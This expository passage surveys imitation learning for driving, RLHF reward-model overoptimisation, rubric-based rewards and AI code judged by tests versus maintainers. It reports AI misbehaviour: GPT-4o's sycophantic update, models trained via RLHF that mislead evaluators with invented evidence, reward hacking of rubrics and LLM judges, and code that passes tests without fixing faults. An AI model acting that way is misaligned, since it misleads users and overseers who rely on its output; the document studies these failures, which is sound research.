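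The obvious remedy is to supply the missing input. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, gives its experimental planner a rough route to follow (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Other missing inputs are harder to identify. The planner receives a summary of the road, the traffic lights and other road users instead of camera images, and the researchers suspect that details missing from the summary are one reason why its loss levels off.

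### When more information makes driving worse

Giving a network more inputs can also make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although it is braking that causes the light to come on. An identical network with the dashboard hidden has to rely on cues such as pedestrians, and drives better.

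The brake light is a thought experiment, but some invented numbers show why the problem would barely raise the loss. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first picture of each braking period, when the light is still off, and in the first picture afterwards, when it is still on. That is two errors in 600 pictures, or 0.33%. But a car driving itself by this rule would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

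The guarantee for a perfect copy still holds, because a perfect copy would have to brake in the first picture too, and so would have to recognise the pedestrian. But the one picture in which the driver decides to brake has little effect on the average loss, like the few hard tokens in a long document.

If the camera could not see the hazard at all, even a policy that minimised the loss exactly would rely on the light. It would start braking about once a minute, as often as the driver, but at moments unrelated to any danger. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

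De Haan and colleagues measured the effect on simulated control tasks and Atari games. They gave some networks the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a number on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on recordings held back from training. The scores of networks without the extra input approached the expert's as the number of recordings grew, while networks with it needed many more recordings to do equally well, or never did. In *Pong*, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

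They also reproduce another team's results for driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with an error of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the habit of repeating the previous action the "copycat problem" and proposes a way to reduce it using recordings alone. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that works with any subset of its inputs. They find the right subset by letting the network act, or by asking an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. This took far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger.

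### Adding a penalty for crashes

Another approach is to combine imitation with a reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this at Waymo with over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The program learned normal driving from the recordings, through cloning. It learned what to avoid from a simple reward that deducted points when it came within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.

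The table compares four programs, all trained on the hardest tenth of segments. "Imitation in simulation" means the program practises in a simulator and learns to make its journeys resemble human ones. A failure means the car hits something or leaves the road at any time in the ten seconds.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
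|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, adding the reward to cloning reduced failures by 55%. Lu and colleagues emphasise a reduction of 38%, which matches the combined method's improvement over imitation in simulation. Across all segments, imitation in simulation did about as well as the combined method and covered more distance, so the reward helped mainly in rare and dangerous situations. The combined method may also have been safer partly because it drove less far, although a small bonus for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

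The recordings were still necessary because the reward did not depend on how smoothly or how far the program drove. The program trained on the reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the human driver's distance.

All four programs were far below human level. Failing in 3.6% of ten-second segments means a collision or a departure from the road about every four and a half minutes. The simulator exaggerates this somewhat, because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined program, and in 15 of them another vehicle hit the program's car after it strayed from the human driver's path, where a real driver might have braked.

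### Whether a lower loss means better driving

Engineers can test a driving program cheaply in an open-loop test, which compares its predictions with recorded driving. In a closed-loop test, the program drives in a simulator or on a road, and its own actions determine what it meets next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the program can recover from them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these tests also often mark valid driving as wrong because the recorded driver did something else.

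They can reward poor driving too. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, a model can score well by assuming the car will keep moving as it is now, according to *LaWanle* (2026). This is much the same shortcut as in the copycat problem, and it works because a car on a clear road usually keeps doing what it was doing.

Baniodeh and colleagues provide the best evidence that a lower loss helps. They trained models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models predicted the movements of eight road users at a time, as sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of small movements. The researchers suspect that this vocabulary also limits compounding errors, because it gives the model less precise information. As they increased training computing power, data and model size together, the log loss fell smoothly towards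 a lower limit.

They then let the models drive in 30-second simulations, in which some of the other road users could react. Ten times a second, the program generated 128 possible paths and chose one that was close to the others on average, with an adjustment for progress. This resembles the minimum Bayes risk method in translation. As the computing power for pretraining rose, the number of failures also fell, along a curve with the same general shape as the loss.

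However, this result depends on what counts as a failure. A simulation failed if the program caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so a car that safely arrived well ahead of the human would count as a failure. Two of the three conditions measure how closely the program resembles the driver, which is also what the loss measures. The trend shows that models with a lower loss stay closer to human driving when they control the car, which earlier work gave reason to doubt. It doesn't show how much of the improvement was in safety.

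The earlier studies that found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results mostly compared models with different designs and objectives, while Baniodeh and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed only the scale. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reconciles the findings by concluding that the relation holds within one family of models but not between families. An engineer can therefore use the loss to decide whether a larger version of the same model is worth training, but not to choose between two different designs.

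More data may also stop helping. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), cloned drivers improved in simulation with more training scenes, but the gains had nearly levelled off by about 20,000 scenes. That is a small dataset compared with Waymo's, so the plateau may be specific to that model and simulator.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a way to improve the driving without collecting more recordings. It observes that the usual losses give the most weight to distant points on a predicted path, where errors are largest, and less to the nearby points, which the car reaches first. A measure of position alone can also miss a sudden jerk between two points. The method keeps the end of the predicted path fixed and adjusts the earlier points so that a car could follow them smoothly. This was enough to win a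 closed-loop driving competition, even though the programs it started from had learned by copying people who already drove smoothly.

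## Chatbot answers scored by people and by models trained on their judgements

A recording of a human driver contains an action to copy at every moment. A request such as "help me tell my brother I can't lend him money" has no single correct reply, and two excellent replies may share hardly a word. Engineers usually start by training a model to imitate replies that people wrote, but people often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made GPT-4 more truthful, bases its training objective on these judgements.

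### Turning comparisons into a score

First, people read a request with two replies and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a language model altered to output a single number r for each reply. The standard assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

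A lead of 1 point means that 73% of people would prefer A, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training minimises the log loss on the recorded choices, which is the spam filter's logistic loss applied to the difference between two scores instead of a single score. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change that difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to another.

If the formula fits, a reward model at the population optimum predicts exactly how often people would choose each reply. Those choices depend on who the people are and how long they had to read. If most of them choose the more confident of two replies, the model gives that reply the higher score, whether or not it is right.

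In the last step, engineers train the chatbot to maximise

average score − β · KL(new model‖base model),

where the base model is the chatbot before this step. The divergence averages over the new model's replies, so it is large when the new model often writes things that the base model hardly ever would. The number β sets the price of moving away.

The optimal model multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the base model writes two replies equally often, and they score 1 and 0. At β = 1, the optimal model writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes the lower-scoring one about once in 22,000 times. Engineers add the penalty because they don't trust the global optimum without it, which is whatever reply the reward model scores highest, however strange. Exact search in translation similarly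 returned whatever the model rated most probable.

Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use a reward model. The chatbot writes n replies, and the program returns the one the reward model scores highest.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

To find out when a rising score stops meaning better replies, researchers would need fresh human judgements at every stage, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

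The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. For best-of-n selection, they found that the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and the original chatbot's average score is zero. The divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The number a describes how fast the replies improve at first, and b how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The peak comes at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b. The table uses illustrative values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

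| Best of | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula d(a − b·log d) fit the reinforcement learning results better. Reinforcement learning also produced far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

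Larger reward models had a smaller b. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, since the gold score at any divergence was no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

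Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from replies unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may always have been better in its training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a reply that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 2 points above average on gold. A higher proxy score would therefore still mean a better reply on average.

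The experiment leaves out errors in people's own judgements. It treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, but real people sometimes choose a reply that only appears to be what they wanted.

### Curves with other shapes

Selecting replies with an imperfect proxy does not always lower their quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that scores every reply too high by the same amount. It still ranks replies perfectly, so selecting on it can only help. Wahi also summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found four possible patterns in quality as selection gets stronger: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

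Overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model, in direct alignment methods, where engineers train the chatbot on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

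Other researchers have changed the reward model so that it underrates unfamiliar replies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a chatbot trained on such a model did better without the KL penalty than with it, while one trained on an ordinary reward model did much worse without it. The peak in quality therefore depends on the reward model, and training may stop before reaching it.

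Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the true quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a divergence of at most K, the gain in quality cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given request. Each half of this bound has a simple explanation. Picking the best of n replies costs about log n in divergence, and the best of n normal draws lies at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, which gives √(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, so they can't help anyone pick out a reply better than the best of those 2M.

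The practical advice is to let the divergence grow with log M, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. Collecting more comparisons helps only a little. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this over that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew about as slowly as predicted. But for the smallest proxy, √(log M) and plain log M fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.992 and 0.990, so the results are better evidence for the slow growth than for the exact formula. The fits were looser when the labels contained noise, as human labels do.

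### What would make a proxy safe to optimise

One way to make a proxy safe is to require that no change to the chatbot can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Joar Skalse and colleagues studied this condition in 2022. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) summarises their result as showing that only a rescaled version of the true reward meets the condition, which is no help to someone who doesn't know the true reward.

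A low error on test data is a weaker requirement. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues prove that, for a given source of data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one on the true reward. But for any fixed average error above zero, regret can still be high for some realistic sources of data, and penalties for moving away from the base model do not remove the problem.

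Both statements can hold because optimisation selects for whatever the proxy overrates. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's only mistake is to score a worthless kind of reply as 1. If this kind makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error is only 0.001, yet the chatbot may write nothing else. If every possible reply makes up at least a share q of the data, an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/q on any one reply, and by the earlier argument about proxies the regret is at most 2ε/q. This guarantee is unattainable for text. At 1.69 nats per token, a typical reply of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^−73, and ε would have to be smaller than that for the bound to be useful.

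Laidlaw and colleagues ask for less and get a more usable guarantee. They require only that proxy and true reward have a correlation r on the base model's own replies. They measure the distance moved by the chi-squared divergence χ², the average over the new model's replies of (new probability / base probability) − 1. With both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

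For best-of-n selection on a single request, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, choosing the best of 5 replies is guaranteed to raise true quality by at least 0.45 standard deviations on average. The guaranteed gain is only 0.05 for the best of 20, and no gain is guaranteed for the best of 25. The true gain may well keep rising beyond that, but a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary replies is not enough to show it.

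In the researchers' chatbot experiment, a larger reward model again stood in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.4 on it. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while the best settings of the KL and chi-squared penalties raised it to 16.8 and 16.9. The penalties therefore prevented the large drop but improved little on the base model. For other tasks, the researchers also trained on the true reward to see how high a score was achievable. They didn't do this for the chatbot because they found that it could exploit the "true" reward model too, given enough optimisation.

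*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how much protection a KL penalty gives depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. Suppose one in a million of the original chatbot's replies contains a phrase that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000, while the rest average zero. Training the chatbot to write the phrase once in a thousand replies raises its average score by about 10 but adds only 0.006 nats of divergence. If errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning roughly that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence, and its replies may be no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality indefinitely.

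Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, whose scores looked consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that scored very highly on Starling 7B, the larger of the two. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is reassuring about large isolated errors, but the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which the researchers say seems not to hold in practice. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists the conditions under which optimising a proxy remains safe among the most important open problems in its field.

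### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

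The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably made the shift worse. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the causes, so the incident does not prove that the ratings alone caused the shift.

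The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The live comparison was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether users liked the replies, which is roughly what the new reward measured too. A model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The expert testers' doubts came from a different kind of judgement. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may think differently a year later, and ratings collected at the time would miss that change.

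### Approval without correctness

People can recognise flattery fairly easily once they look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human judgement can also produce errors that people fail to notice. They chose tasks with right answers so that they could compare what evaluators believed with the truth.

In the main task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge its answers, gave them the passage and three minutes per question, and paid them more for correct verdicts. They trained the model with two reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other from careful human judgements of similar arguments. In a second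 task, the model wrote programs, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each one. In training, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
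| Two simplest tests (programs) | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the second reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they were not trying less hard. The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers often relied on irrelevant evidence or switched partway through to supporting the other answer. The trained model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, in one case statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing.

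Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. So the problem probably came from the original reward rather than the training method.

The models were small by later standards, and the researchers did not test whether evaluators with more skill or time would have been harder to fool. Even so, the result concerns evaluators' own mistakes, which Gao and colleagues' design excluded. Collecting more comparisons would not remove these mistakes, because it only makes a reward model better at predicting evaluators' judgements. A test of human-level performance that relied on the same evaluators would have shown progress.

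### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgement of a reply into separate questions, which are easier for an evaluator to answer than weighing everything at once. In 2025, Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. For each conversation, doctors from a group of 262 wrote criteria that add or deduct points. One criterion might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and another might deduct 8 for recommending a dose without asking the patient's age. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is its total points, including deductions, divided by the most it could earn.

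Rubrics started as a way to test models, but a score that a computer can calculate can also serve as a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using checklists this way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. It reported a relative improvement of up to 28% on part of HealthBench over training on a single overall grade from a language model. The idea spread quickly, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that uses rubrics for following instructions, creative writing, research reports and emergency medicine.

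Models can exploit rubrics too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on medical questions. About 90% of the criteria in the paper's own rubrics gave credit for including something, and about 9% for leaving something out. The same patterns appeared more weakly on HealthBench, where the shares are 76% and 22.5%. The paper describes this as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. That explanation is plausible, because a model can meet criteria for including things by adding more to its answer, but the two sets of rubrics may differ in other ways.

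How a rubric treats faults also changes what it rewards. In a conversation with 20 points available and one possible deduction of 8, a reply that earns 12 points but commits the fault scores (12 − 8)/20, or 20%, under HealthBench's rule. A blank reply scores zero. The 2026 paper also calculated scores that turn each deduction into credit for avoiding the fault, to put all criteria on one scale. The faulty reply then scores 12/28, or 43%, and the blank reply scores 8/28, or 29%. Every model scored higher under this rule because the models avoided most of the faults.

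The language model that applies the rubric also introduces errors. Wahi describes a production system that automatically revised a chatbot's instructions to improve its ratings from such a judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. The system's job was to identify defects, and it became no more precise at that. Nobody had retrained the chatbot, so a model can exploit a judge's flaws even when its weights are fixed.

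### Treating requirements as samples

A model trained on a rubric might meet the written criteria but not those that nobody wrote down. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (October 2026) proposed treating this as a sampling problem. They suggested judging a model on requirements it has not seen, as well as on unseen examples, which statisticians already use.

They define a requirement as a loss function, a set of situations to average it over, and a threshold τ, which is the highest acceptable average. The designer imagines a large population of such requirements and trains on a sample of them, aiming to minimise the probability that a requirement drawn at random from the population is not met.

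The thresholds matter because an ordinary average lets a low loss on one requirement make up for a high loss on another. Suppose two requirements each have a threshold of 0.10. A model with losses of 0.02 and 0.15 fails the second requirement, yet its average of 0.085 is lower than that of a model that meets both with losses of 0.09. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have in mind cases like the imitation loss in driving, where slightly better predictions on wide roads can hide worse handling of rare hazards.

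Their simplest guarantee applies to a finished model. An examiner draws fresh requirements and tests the model on a few fresh situations for each. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and the examiner wants to catch any model that breaks more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. When the examiner draws a requirement that the model breaks by that much, 35 situations are enough to expose the failure at least half the time. Each requirement drawn therefore has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing such a model, and the model has less than a 5% chance of passing 120 in a row. The examination takes 4,200 test situations, however large the model is.

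This holds only for a model that was fixed before the examination. If engineers use the results to choose between models or to improve one, they need new requirements for the next examination. Otherwise its results will be biased, just as a model's loss is biased on the data used to choose it.

The paper also gives a method that repeatedly trains a model on a weighted average of the requirements, raising the weights of those that are failing. It then answers each request with one of the resulting models, chosen at random. This provably satisfies every training requirement if a single model could satisfy them all by a margin and each round of training comes close enough to its optimum. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must train on before its success extends to unseen ones.

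Current tests of training with rubrics are narrower. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests on the other 1,000. The test conversations are new, but their criteria come from the same project, so any concern that its doctors tended to overlook is missing from both sets. A stricter test would keep whole kinds of criteria out of training, such as all those about admitting uncertainty, or use criteria from people with a different idea of good advice.

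Even that test would depend on where the requirements come from. Its guarantees apply only to the population of requirements that the designer chose, and a thousand near-copies of one criterion are little more useful than the original. The method can show that a model generalises from the written proxies to similar ones, but people must still judge whether the population as a whole represents what people want.

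### Whether a rubric is the task's loss

There is a good case for treating a rubric as the loss for a task like medical advice. Doctors wrote the criteria in advance, anyone can read them, and critics can object to a particular line, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters. Examiners have long graded medical students in a similar way. If a profession agrees on what a good answer does and avoids, it is hard to say what the score leaves out about quality. A rubric also makes advice easier to check, which by verifier's law should make the task easier for AI to master.

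Arora and colleagues also compared the models with people by asking physicians to write their own replies to HealthBench conversations. Physicians working alone scored lower than the models. When given the models' replies to work from, physicians could improve on those from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. By the rubric's standard, the newer models had reached human level.

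The comparison also shows the weakness of that standard, because doctors seldom write long replies to strangers, and criteria that give credit for each point favour whoever mentions the most. A patient may be better off with three sentences they will remember. The criteria assess only the reply, and HealthBench has no record of whether any patient got well. The gap between a good score and a patient's recovery is like the one between a patient's costs and needs, though probably smaller.

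Adding up points also assumes that enough small merits can outweigh a serious fault. A similar assumption makes some goals hard to state under the reward hypothesis. Thresholds avoid this problem, but somebody has to set them. A rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include, and a doctor writing one would not think to forbid invented statistics. Such an omission does little harm when the rubric is used to grade people, or models that never trained on it. But when a model is trained on the rubric, the training does nothing to discourage faults the rubric leaves out.

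A rubric is best regarded as a proxy that people can inspect and correct. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model gives good advice, unless the model was trained on that rubric. In that case, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as criteria not used in training, evaluators with enough time to check the facts, or records of how patients fared.

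## Software written to pass tests

A person or a model has to judge whether a reply meets each line of a rubric. For computer code, engineers can often write tests instead, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A computer can do this in seconds, which makes programming the standard example of a task with a computable objective. But the people who maintain software also want code that works on untested inputs, fits the rest of the program and is clear to whoever has to change it next.

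### Rewards that a program can check

A verifier is a procedure that checks an output automatically, such as a set of tests. In a common form of training with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at one problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a 1 if it passes or a 0 if it fails. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing, so engineers need problems that it can sometimes solve. They don't need anyone to write solutions for it to copy.

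Jason Wei, an AI researcher, turned this into a general conjecture in 2025. Under verifier's law, as Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls it, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how well the task meets five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
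- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A sudoku meets these conditions, since it is slow to solve but quick to check. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it helps people takes years. Preparing an answer key for a mathematics competition, or a thorough set of tests for code, can make checking easier.

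Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, offered a similar rule in a note that Willison (2025) reproduces. A model has to be able to practise, so its environment must be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Code meets all three requirements, while the treaty that has to hold for fifty years meets none. Karpathy's rule requires only that a score exists, whereas Wei's fourth condition also requires the score to be right.

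That fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or could handle ten times as many users. His evidence for the law is also weaker than it looks. Most AI benchmarks are easy to check and models have solved most of them, but he notes that hard-to-check benchmarks seldom become popular. The evidence therefore includes few of the tasks that would show whether difficulty of checking is what holds AI back.

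Tests fall short of the fourth condition because they cover only some inputs. Suppose a function should return whether a number is prime, and the tests check 2, 7, 9 and 10. A program that returns "yes" for 2 and 7 and "no" for everything else passes, and so does a correct program. Both are global optima of the test reward, so the reward does not favour the correct one. Tests can also reject a program that follows the instructions exactly.

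### What maintainers reject

Researchers have measured the first kind of error on SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the most widely cited test of AI programming. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a person fixed it, and writes a change. The change passes if it satisfies tests that the original code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. The model doesn't see these tests.

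In a real project, a change that passes the tests still has to go to a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, who reads it and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and said whether they would merge each one.

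The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, although on average they judged them to be about 90% of the way to acceptable. METR treats these rejections as noise in the reviewing and divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of the problems, the model scores 50%.

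On this scale, the models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It was also nearly the same when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way there, so the maintainers were not just objecting to details.

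Maintainers gave three kinds of reason for rejecting a change that had passed the tests: it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, it broke other code, or it did not fix the fault. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes that did not fix the fault. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many problems that earlier models had failed, but with poor code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models on quality.

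METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These numbers are rough because most SWE-bench problems are of similar length, but METR is confident that the difference is large. It is much less sure that merge rates are also improving more slowly than test scores. It estimated that they were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly, but this gap fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best at the time of their release.

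The main caveat is that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the 47 human changes were final versions produced through review and revision. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. The review conditions were also artificial, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised human changes that were already in the code. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

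An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (August 2025), did count missing tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two large projects an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, one per task, and found none that a project could merge as it stood. The table shows how many had each type of fault.

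| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests were more likely to have a working main function, but the other faults were about as common in both columns. Only four changes passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the test results were almost no help in predicting anything the tests did not measure directly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These were large, mature projects with strict standards, whereas a script that somebody will use once needs neither documentation nor tests.

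METR drew these tasks from a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them. It thinks the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge makes that result a little less surprising. The slowdown has probably not lasted. In a February 2026 progress report, METR said that newer models appear to speed developers up, and that the raw data appear to understate the speedup because some developers declined to take part or to include some of their work.

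### Later models, and changes that were merged

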